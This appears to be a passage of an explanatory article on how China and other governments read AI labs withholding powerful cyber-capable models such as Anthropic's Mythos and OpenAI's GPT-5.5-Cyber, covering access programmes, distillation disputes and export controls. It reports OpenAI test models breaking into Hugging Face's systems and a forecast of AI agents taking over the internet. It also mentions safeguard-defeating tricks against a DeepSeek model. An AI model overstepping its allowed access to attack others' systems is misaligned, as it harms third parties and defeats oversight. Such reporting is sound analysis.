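# How rival governments read an AI lab's decision to withhold a model

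## What it means to withhold an AI model, and which models have been withheld

Withholding an AI model, or non-release, means finishing a model and then not offering it to the general public. AI companies, known as labs, have done this since at least 2019. They have usually given safety as the reason, saying the model might help people break into computers, build weapons or pass off machine-written text as human. In 2026 the practice became a matter between governments, after the American lab Anthropic withheld a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. A rival government also has to consider the possibility of strategic hoarding, which can look exactly like caution from the outside. In strategic hoarding, the lab or the state behind it keeps a capability from others to gain or preserve an advantage over them.

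### What a lab can do with a finished model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its maker trains it by running huge quantities of text and other data through a program and gradually adjusting the program's internal numbers, called weights or parameters. Few companies can pay for this. OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But the trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. The important questions about a release are therefore who holds the weights and who may send requests to the model.

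Labs release most frontier models without giving up control of the weights. The lab runs the model on its own servers or a cloud company's, and customers reach it through an app or their own software. The lab can watch the traffic, block requests and close accounts. It can therefore release a model to everyone and still withhold some of its capabilities, either by training it to refuse certain requests or by adding classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous topics.

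The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file itself. Anyone can download it, run it, retrain it and remove its refusals, and the developer cannot take it back. This mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, but they refused to help, so it used an openly available Chinese model instead, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*.

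Under restricted access, which falls between full release and none, a lab offers a model only to users it has chosen, such as particular companies or agencies. A lab may also keep a model internal, so that only its own staff can run it.

A lab that withholds a model from the public can still use it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its scientists had used one restricted model, Mythos 5, to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. OpenAI used its own restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to examine widely used software and found more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI is working with the software's maintainers to repair the flaws, but until that is done, the company knows of weaknesses that most of the world does not.

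A lab that withholds a model also decides who else can use it. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its first withheld cyber model. Under the current rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

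Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A competitor that can send enough requests to a public model can copy some of its ability without access to the weights. This gives a lab a reason to limit access, though its safety and commercial motives are hard to separate. Export controls are laws that prohibit transferring goods, software or technology to foreigners or require a licence to do so. The United States has long applied them to advanced chips bound for China. In June 2026 it applied them to two Anthropic models, and for a time the lab no longer decided who could use those models.

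### GPT-2, 2019

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a much smaller version, saying it feared malicious uses such as fabricated news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August. In November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, it released the full model, which has 1.5 billion parameters and is small by present standards.

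Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's danger for publicity, an accusation labs have faced ever since. OpenAI released the weights to everyone after nine months. Unlike in the 2026 cases, it did not favour any group of customers in the meantime.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The public first learned of Anthropic's Mythos when a draft blog post about the model and its risks leaked through a misconfigured publishing system, as Platformer recounted in *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. On 7 April 2026 the company officially announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make it generally available. It published a *System Card* (2026), a long report of the model's test results.

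Access went instead to members of a programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch group consisted of Anthropic and eleven partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

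Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview so that defenders could repair important software before similar abilities spread to people who would misuse them, which it expected to happen soon. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, mostly without human steering. For flaws not yet repaired, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that hide a flaw's details but let anyone confirm later that the company knew of it when the hash was published.

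In the same announcement, Anthropic also wrote that these abilities made it more pressing for America and friendly countries to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, and it reported ongoing talks with American officials about the model's offensive and defensive uses. This does not contradict the safety reason, but a reader in a rival government did not need to speculate about strategic motives, because Anthropic had stated one alongside the safety reason.

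Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the arrangement a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. On 2 June Anthropic expanded it to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, including operators of power, water and hospital systems (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report that SiliconANGLE repeated in *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In its June post, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. It also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

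### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

One week later, on 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on sale to the public with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic charged the same for both, $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens, which was 60 per cent cheaper than Mythos Preview.

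Seven days is a short time in which to solve a problem that no developer had solved. What Anthropic described at the launch is less mysterious than that: it made the safeguards strong by making them blunt. When a classifier detects a request about a forbidden area, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic admitted that this would catch harmless requests too, and put the share of sessions affected at under 5 per cent. The limits covered four areas:

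- **Cybersecurity.** The classifiers block work on exploiting flaws and the other stages of an attack.
- **Biology and chemistry.** Most requests in these fields go to the older model, including ordinary research questions, because Anthropic no longer trusted a narrow filter aimed at bioweapons.
- **Distillation.** The classifiers look for attempts to copy the model's abilities through mass questioning. Anthropic said it had earlier identified large-scale attempts to train competing models "in authoritarian countries".
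- **Frontier model development.** Fable 5 does not help with a narrow set of tasks in building rival frontier models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many machines.

Anthropic explained the last of these limits in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe the danger was. Two days after launch, it changed the mechanism so that flagged requests now fall back to an older model, as in the other three areas. One section heading in the card calls the original version "competitive use safeguards". A lab could want this limit because it feared reckless development or because it feared competition, so of the four it is the hardest to read as a safety measure alone.

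Access to both models stopped within days, when the US government's export-control directive took effect. Anthropic later restored access and again released a model in public and restricted versions on 1 September, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and in November, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the restricted version, for vetted customers, at $8 and $40 per million tokens, the same as the public one. Outside the guarded subjects, the two versions perform almost the same. On one test of scientific computing tasks, the restricted version scored 75.3 per cent and the public one 74.6.

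Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for the advanced cyber abilities through three tiers. The lowest is open to individuals who prove their identity. The middle tier admits up to 75 people per organisation, for authorised attacks on their own or a client's systems. The highest admits up to 25, for testing power grids, the systems that move money between banks, and the like. Anthropic reviews every application for the highest tier "in collaboration with the US government".

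### GPT-5.5-Cyber and OpenAI's access rules

In April 2026, OpenAI began to rely less on limiting what its models could do and more on verifying who was using them, according to Axios's *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). On 7 May it followed with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a special version of GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. OpenAI said in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) that it had not designed this version to be much more capable, but had trained it mainly to refuse fewer requests.

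OpenAI set three levels of access. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Defenders whom OpenAI had vetted got the same model with fewer refusals. A small group responsible for critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as authorised break-in tests, under stronger identity checks and monitoring. OpenAI told applicants in June that approval for the second level did not automatically bring the third.

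Users with these permissions can get much more help with hacking than the public can. In an OpenAI test made up of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a successor to GPT-5.5-Cyber, carried out 95 per cent of them, while the public model it was built on carried out 1.5 per cent. By late November 2026 GPT-5.5-Cyber was open only to existing customers, and OpenAI plans to remove it from its developer service on 1 February 2027. Under OpenAI's current rules, the newer GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval, and a commercial contract does not guarantee access.

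### Withheld, or just not released yet

Labs always have models that the public cannot use, and most of the reasons are unrelated to danger. A model may still be in testing, it may be an experiment not meant for sale, or it may cost too much to run for millions of people. Anthropic declared Fable 5 safe for everyone but still planned to remove it from the standard subscription plans after two weeks, because it was unsure it had enough computing capacity.

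OpenAI has repeatedly publicized work by models it had not released. In February 2026, it ran an internal model on ten research-level problems and published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). That model is better classed as unreleased than as withheld, since a lab can publish a model's proofs months before it has a product to sell. Anthropic, by contrast, held back Mythos Preview expressly because of what the model could do.

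Companies keep some models internal for a mix of the two reasons. OpenAI explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that in July 2026 it suspended its staff's limited use of a model built for very long tasks, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI described one of the models that broke into Hugging Face that month as an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended to release. According to Gizmodo, the company said it had since deactivated and encrypted that model.

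GPT-6 Astra moved from one category to the other within a week. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented work by an internal version of Astra, described only as OpenAI's next major model. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a level in its safety policy for models that can break into well-defended systems without human help. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. On 1 September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. Two days later it released Astra to a limited set of organisations. Paying customers were to get access within days, but the most advanced cyber functions were still reserved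 for a group of testers.

Even the delay had more than one cause. A spokesperson told Forlini that OpenAI lost some weeks when it paused everything after the Hugging Face break-in, then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe. To outsiders, Astra was a powerful model that OpenAI had and nobody else could buy on both 6 August and 8 August. The only change they could see was in OpenAI's own explanation.

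## How China has read American labs' restraint

People in China could not officially use Claude even before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Anthropic does not offer its models there, and in 2025 it also blocked Chinese-controlled companies, citing American national security, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The April 2026 announcement therefore took away nothing that China officially had, but it gave a group of American companies, and later organisations in more than a dozen other countries, access to the model, which Chinese organisations could not get.

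Chinese complaints can be sorted into three kinds. Some critics think Anthropic should have released the model to everyone. Others accept that it is too dangerous for general release and object only to China's exclusion. Others fear the capability, whoever holds it. Chinese officials have mostly complained about the capability and the exclusion, while the objections to withholding itself come mainly from commentators and AI researchers.

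Some speakers are also more authoritative than others. A minister's signed article or a spokesperson's answer at a press conference is a government position, though it is prepared for an audience. State media express the official line in more heated language. University analysts and consultants can speak more freely, but they have their own clients or funders. Anonymous officials may be franker still, but readers cannot tell who they are or why they talked.

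### Officials on the models themselves

Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence and secret police agency, is the most senior person to discuss the withheld models in public. On 13 September 2026 he published a signed article in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the country's internet regulator. He listed six risks from AI and put political security first, warning that hostile forces could use the technology to fabricate rumours cheaply and in bulk.

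Chen raised the models under the next risk, a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber attack and defence. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, reports that he named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in both Chinese and English. Chen wrote that they mark a point at which AI makes it much faster to find software flaws and write malware, and easier to turn both into weapons. He added that some countries and organisations can now carry out complex hacks at far lower cost, which puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, pointed out that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China.

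Access to both models was restricted, yet neither Stan nor Martin reports any complaint from Chen that the labs should have released them more widely. By his own reasoning, a wider release would have made matters worse. He came closest when he separately criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", but that criticism covers every proprietary model, including those on general sale. Chen also called AI an "international public good" that should help poorer countries catch up. As a security minister, he presumably does not want everyone to be able to download a model that can find flaws in power grids, but Martin does not report any attempt by Chen to reconcile that concern with his call to share AI's benefits.

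His fear is ordinary for a security official. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. The American government was also using the model that worried Chen. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency had Mythos Preview by April. Chen did not mention China's own cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies.

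Officials in Beijing had voiced the same worry in private a month earlier. In August, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who said the officials feared someone could turn Mythos and similar American models into offensive weapons. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* reproduces the opening of the story, in which the officials also ask why Anthropic denies China access "for normal purposes". They wanted access for China and, as far as the report goes, did not ask Anthropic to release the model to everyone.

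Anonymous reports like this one deserve caution, especially a few weeks before a summit. But an official who wanted to make Anthropic look bad would be unlikely to show anxiety, and Chen's later public article matched the private account on the danger of the models. Both make the August report more believable on this point than its sourcing alone would.

### Shut out of Glasswing

In the spring of 2026, at a closed-door meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, and they refused. The New York Times broke the story, and TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarised it. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, had hosted the meeting as a Track 2 dialogue, an unofficial conversation that often prepares the way for formal talks. The exchange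 alarmed staff at the White House National Security Council, and American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

That last claim is an inference about a Chinese decision by American officials who were already suspicious. But if they were right, the request is good evidence of what Beijing believed, because a government that thought the warnings about Mythos were a sales pitch would have had little reason to ask for the model.

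Meanwhile, Anthropic's Glasswing list came to include NATO and institutions in Japan and South Korea, according to Fortune (2026). To Beijing, it would have looked much like a list of American allies, though Anthropic could say that it was protecting critical systems in countries it trusted.

The most detailed Chinese account of the harm done by exclusion comes from China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC. *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions in the English-language newsletter ChinaTalk, translates their argument at length. The analysts note that Chinese banks, power companies, hospitals and government offices run much of the same open-source software and the same operating systems as everyone else, and that Mythos has found many serious flaws in these systems. Glasswing members can learn of a flaw, then write and install a fix. Chinese vendors cannot get the same information,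 so they have to look for the flaws themselves, and their systems stay open to attack for longer.

The IDC analysts also expected the gap to grow. Glasswing members share research and tools, which makes each of them better at the next round of defence, while Chinese firms develop their methods alone and are short of skilled people. The analysts' complaint does not depend on hostile intent, because Chinese firms would be just as exposed if Anthropic had acted entirely from caution.

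They probably overstated part of the harm. When the maintainers of an open-source program repair a flaw, they publish the repair, and a hospital in Chengdu can install it as easily as one in Chicago. Chinese defenders are at the greatest disadvantage before publication, when Glasswing members know of a flaw and they do not, and in software made in China, which Glasswing members have little reason to examine. Publication also puts users everywhere at risk if they are slow to install the repair, since an attacker can study it to work out what was broken.

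Anthropic has its own evidence for keeping China out. Days before Chen's article, it published a threat report on a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to hunt for software flaws. Martin writes that the group, which included two people Anthropic identified as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. The group had no official access to any Claude model.

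### Protection money, or a sensible precaution

Chinese writers outside the government were quicker than officials to discuss why Anthropic had withheld the model. Founder Park, an outlet for entrepreneurs, published the most cynical answer in April. Its author wrote that selling AI access and memberships makes money, but "collecting protection money makes money too". The author then imagined a sales pitch in which Amodei announces that AI can now break into anything, that evil nations will have the same ability within a year, and that Mythos will protect any upright company that shares Anthropic's values. He tells customers to wire their payment and says Anthropic will decide who gets protection first.

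The joke reflects an objection to withholding models. Founder Park argued that the industry had come to assume that anyone could buy the best models, and that businesses everywhere had built on this assumption. If labs stopped selling their best models, weaker competitors could no longer distil them, and would even struggle to find out how they solved problems. On this account, labs would withhold models to make money and stay ahead, and the American government has little to do with the decision.

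Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, was milder. Its writer thought Anthropic had real safety concerns but was also signaling its power over prices and customers. The writer expected Mythos Preview's price to become the standard if models of this class ever went on sale.

Neither prediction has held up well. In June Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale for less than half that price, and by November it was charging even less. A lab collecting protection money would probably have kept the product scarce for longer than nine weeks. But Founder Park's point about distillation still holds, because Anthropic built safeguards against copying into the public version.

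Other Chinese writers defended the decision. GeekPark, the technology outlet that owns Founder Park, ran an opinion piece that called the launch a "high-stakes bet" on Anthropic's doctrine of responsible AI. Its author reasoned that defenders would act only if Anthropic disclosed the threat, but that opening up the capability could set off a catastrophe. The author admitted that nobody yet knew whether the judgement was right. A Chinese security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an told another outlet that Glasswing made sense as a first step. Wen'an thought Mythos mainly lowered the skill needed for an attack, so it was reasonable to let large companies examine their own systems before amateurs got hold of something similar.

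On 17 April the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2026) described the limited release of Mythos as "defence first" and repeated, without questioning it, the stated aim of keeping the model away from hackers. It treated Mythos as both a threat and an opportunity, since fear of the model would bring business to Chinese security firms. But the article introduced Mythos as a model launched by "the United States", which may be shorthand but shows how easily press coverage can conflate a lab with its country.

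ChinaTalk found the Chinese technology press less cynical than one might expect, and described its attitude as slightly grudging esteem. Chinese readers nicknamed Claude the "anti-China AI", but many kept using it. Some also admired Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon, which had tried to make the company drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

By June an academic centre at Fudan University, one of China's leading universities, was treating that quarrel differently. Its paper *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) places Glasswing in a longer campaign to build a "safety narrative" that strengthens Anthropic's market position. It argues that every report on misuse and every disclosure of a flaw carries the same message, that danger is close and Anthropic has the means to deal with it. It notes that Anthropic filed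 confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, at a valuation close to a trillion dollars, and three days later called for a coordinated slowdown in frontier development.

The timing is suggestive, but it proves little because the company had been warning about AI for years before its listing. The Fudan analysts' reading of the Pentagon dispute is more revealing. They recorded that the government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the company expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue as a result, yet they still read its refusal as brand-building. It may have been partly that. But if analysts count both profitable and costly caution as marketing, it is hard to see what Anthropic could do to change their minds.

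Much of this scepticism also comes from Americans. The Fudan analysts relied on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", and on David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said the company wanted regulation to suppress cheaper open-source rivals. Chinese critics could therefore repeat claims of a commercial motive that Anthropic's competitors and political opponents had already made.

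### Anthropic's case for an American lead

Anthropic's critics in China could also point to the company's own statements about their country. The fullest is *2028* (2026), a policy paper that Anthropic published on 14 May, five weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. *2028* argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party in AI, and that they could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act soon.

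Anthropic describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, America has tightened controls on chips, stopped Chinese labs from copying its models and spread its AI around the world. When American labs make another leap like Mythos, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and Washington uses its advantage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI rules and trade. In the other, America has left the loopholes open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Party uses them for surveillance, repression and hacking.

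Anthropic gives several reasons for wanting the first world. It argues that powerful AI could let an authoritarian government watch and punish people without needing loyal human enforcers, and points to China's surveillance in Xinjiang as a preview. On safety, it argues that a close race pushes labs to release quickly and governments to avoid regulation. It also thinks Chinese labs are less careful. By its count, only three of thirteen leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. It also cited an American government test in which a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common trick for defeating safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

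All this may be sincere, and parts of it are persuasive, but it also changes how a Chinese official is likely to read Glasswing. In the paper, Anthropic asks readers to imagine that a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first. The Party, it says, would then have had first access to a system that finds and combines software flaws on its own, and could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. Chen Yixin's complaint is almost exactly the same, with the two countries swapped. Anthropic would answer that democracies and dictatorships are not interchangeable, because democratic governments answer to voters and courts. That might satisfy many readers in Washington, but it can hardly reassure Chinese officials, whose government it describes as the danger.

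Anthropic itself linked the withheld model to the rivalry with China. It presented Mythos as a wake-up call that made American policy more urgent, and it quoted a Chinese security analyst who compared China to someone still sharpening swords while the opponent mounts a Gatling gun. The heading of one of its recommendations includes the words "Restrict model access", though that recommendation concerns Chinese labs that copy American models. Anthropic never says in the paper that it withheld Mythos to build a lead, but a reader in Beijing could infer that motive because the paper discusses both the rivalry and restricting access to models.

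### The quarrel over distillation

The two governments clashed most directly over distillation. Labs routinely use the technique to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, but the dispute is about Chinese labs distilling American models without permission. Anthropic says that these labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect the models' answers in bulk and train on them, which gives them near-frontier ability at a fraction of the cost.

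In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen team of training on Claude's outputs. In a report by Fortune (2026), a member of Congress cited the case to promote a bill that would extend export controls to chips used through the cloud. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested sanctions on developers caught stealing intellectual property, after the Beijing lab Moonshot released a system said to rival the best American ones. China's Commerce Ministry warned that it would take "all necessary measures".

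In early September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from Claude and GPT. The Associated Press's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of trying to monopolize the industry.

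The ministry's factual defence is weak. Companies often distil models, but that does not show that Chinese labs refrained from using fake accounts. Anthropic also notes that a Chinese state-owned outlet had described copying from American models as a "back door" on which the country's labs depend. The ministry's legal argument is stronger. In its May paper, Anthropic asked Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which would make little sense if the law were already clear.

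The dispute over distillation matters to how China reads American restraint because distillation raises both safety and competition concerns. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) listed it as one of seven areas of harm, alongside biological misuse and conventional weapons. The company's safety argument is that a copied model may have the original's abilities without its refusals. But losing a commercial lead is a different kind of harm from making a weapon, and listing the two together makes it easier for Beijing to claim that American labs call competition a threat.

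A post on 30 August made that claim explicitly on Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Beijing often uses the account to signal official thinking. According to Bloomberg, the post accused Anthropic of bad behaviour and demanded a clear line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition", which it said all the participating countries had to draw together.

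### A slowdown with chip controls attached

Two weeks later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Beijing more to criticise when he published a long essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wrote that a slowdown would require cooperation with China, which he called "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". He also called a Chinese lead a "grave danger" and urged America to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China to stay ahead.

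The Global Times, a nationalist state-run newspaper, replied at once. Its 13 September editorial said the essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and called it a Cold War playbook for AI. The next day a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, gave a more moderate answer to a question about the essay. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Guo's warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI and serve nobody. Guo said that all parties should work together. The ministry objected to the chip controls and the tone but did not address the idea of slowing down.

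The combination of a slowdown and chip controls understandably provoked the charge of containment. If Beijing agreed to stop for a year while American labs were a year ahead, they would still be a year ahead when both countries restarted. If China also went without advanced chips that year while American companies kept installing them, it would restart further behind. The difference in chips is already large. In May Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

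Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked from Beijing's perspective what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington wants it while restricting China's access to the hardware.

Anthropic had said in May that it believes talks with China have the best prospects when America holds a large lead, partly because a lead gives Washington something to bargain with. The company said a lead also provides "breathing room". A lab that is two years ahead can stop for safety tests without being overtaken. On this view the chip controls make the slowdown possible, and a lab that truly feared AI might well want both.

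But a lab that only wanted to win would also want both, and under the arrangement Beijing would have to trust the stronger party's good intentions after that party had become stronger still. President Trump did not help Amodei's case when, the day after the essay appeared, he played down the calls for a slowdown, said that America was leading China, and added that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times also suggested a commercial motive. According to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), Liu Shaoshan, a director at an AI institute in Shenzhen, suggested that Anthropic wanted to restrict Chinese companies because their open models were competing with its own. Liu acknowledged that safety, national security and business were all mixed together. The coverage again cited an American, this time the investor Chamath Palihapitiya,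 who suspected that Amodei wanted to consolidate control over the technology.

Some readers outside China thought the essay defeated its own purpose. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to Singapore's The Straits Times, a freelance policy adviser said it was unrealistic to call China a grave danger and then expect it to come to the negotiating table. The writer cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against a common threat, but conceded that the study had not looked at political leaders. Leaders may well be less sensitive to insults than voters are. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons while saying much worse things about each other.

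### What Beijing did

Some Chinese institutions tried to build their own Mythos. The security company 360 unveiled two models, one to find flaws and one to automate defence, and its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called the first the "Chinese Mythos". TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"* (2026) reported Zhou's claim that this model had found 3,432 flaws, of which the government had confirmed 105. Zhou admitted that it was 20 to 30 per cent behind the American models, and the company said that China "cannot afford to wait".

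360 sells protection against hackers and profits from alarm, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence of what the government thinks. The admission of a gap is better evidence, since it does not make the company's product look better. Either way, 360 treated Mythos as a real advance that China had to match.

The day after Chen's article, the Cyberspace Administration released a new version of its AI governance framework, which covers autonomous agents and lists "loss of control" as a core risk. The framework is guidance and has no legal force. Chen had also called for China to speed up its system for preventing and managing AI risks. Whatever they think of American labs, Chinese officials evidently take seriously some of the dangers those labs cite when they withhold models.

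Beijing was much more hesitant to punish anyone. The August report said officials were still working on possible countermeasures, including sanctioning American AI companies and adding them to China's list of restricted entities. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* adds that officials had no immediate plans to use these measures, and were preparing them in case Washington acted first against Chinese companies. They also wanted a friendly atmosphere before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, planned for 24 September.

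The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* notes that sanctions on Anthropic would have little commercial effect, because the company does no business in China. Beijing had taken stronger action in June, when the Pentagon blacklisted Alibaba and the carmaker BYD over alleged military links and China responded with export controls on two American rare-earth companies. It did nothing comparable after Anthropic withheld Mythos. Officials were preparing sanctions only in case Washington moved against Chinese firms, which suggests that they cared more about that than about Anthropic's release policy.

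### Fear, bargaining and disbelief

The official statements do not establish that Beijing disbelieves the labs' safety reasons. An official who fears Mythos must believe that the model can do roughly what Anthropic says it can, which is half of Anthropic's explanation for withholding it. The other half concerns Anthropic's motive, which Chen's article, as reported, does not discuss. An official who was fully convinced of Anthropic's good faith could still worry about the National Security Agency, theft of the model, or the company's next chief executive.

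Chinese officials would have reason to call American labs' caution an attempt at monopoly even if they privately believed Anthropic was sincere. Beijing wants Washington to lift its chip controls and wants other countries to adopt Chinese models, and both are more likely if people believe the accusation.

In its post, Yuyuantantian demanded that the United States prove that its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks. At face value this is a reasonable request, since it would put a check on American labs without requiring them to release anything. But China already makes public AI services pass a government security review, while the White House had chosen voluntary arrangements with its labs in June. Meeting the condition would therefore have required little of Beijing, while Washington would have had to change its policy. The post may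 have been a serious proposal, an excuse to delay or an opening bid, and its wording fits all three.

Beijing probably had no single view. In May, a speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that contacts who dealt with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy had reported different reactions. Some officials played Mythos down as one more cyber tool, while others seemed shaken and wanted to discuss it. This account is second-hand, but it fits a government whose security ministry, commerce ministry and propaganda department have different jobs.

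The most explicit distrust of American motives comes from people with no official position. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, wrote on a personal blog that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and that Anthropic could not be trusted to provide it. Liu compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) calls the comparison abhorrent, but reports that several prominent Chinese outlets covered the post sympathetically and that readers overwhelmingly supported the post. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it.

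This was roughly the same community whose writers had shown grudging esteem in April. Anthropic had not become more secretive since then, and had put a Mythos-class model on general sale, though not in China. But the months since had also brought the May paper, the accusations of copying, the American government's June order cutting off foreigners, and the September essay. Zhang's evidence is a selection of posts, not a survey, but the sequence suggests that Chinese technologists were reacting more to what Anthropic and Washington said and did about China than to the decision to withhold a model.

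Zhang also thinks that Chinese observers misjudge how sincere the Americans are. Political analysts in Beijing study balance sheets and opinion polls and expect to find a coordinated plan against China, so they miss the Americans' real convictions and quarrels. At a machine learning conference in Seoul that summer, Zhang told a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years that Amodei believes democracy is better than dictatorship and AI will decide which is stronger, so democracies must keep the lead. The attendee was baffled and asked whether there was really nothing else to it.

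## What changes when the lab's government controls access

An official in Beijing could reasonably count Anthropic's models among America's capabilities, even though Anthropic is a private company that sued its own government in 2026. American law binds the company whatever its managers intend, so Washington may be able to decide who has access to a model. Anthropic also works with American agencies and has said that it wants America to stay ahead. Military planners have to allow for what a rival could do if the company and the White House reconciled, which could happen quickly.

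There is also a case for treating a lab and its government as separate actors. In 2026, Anthropic refused its government's demands and fought it in court, which an arm of the state would be unlikely to do. In the same months, though, it reportedly sent engineers to help a spy agency.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", even in its most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic kept its two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to reach an agreement.

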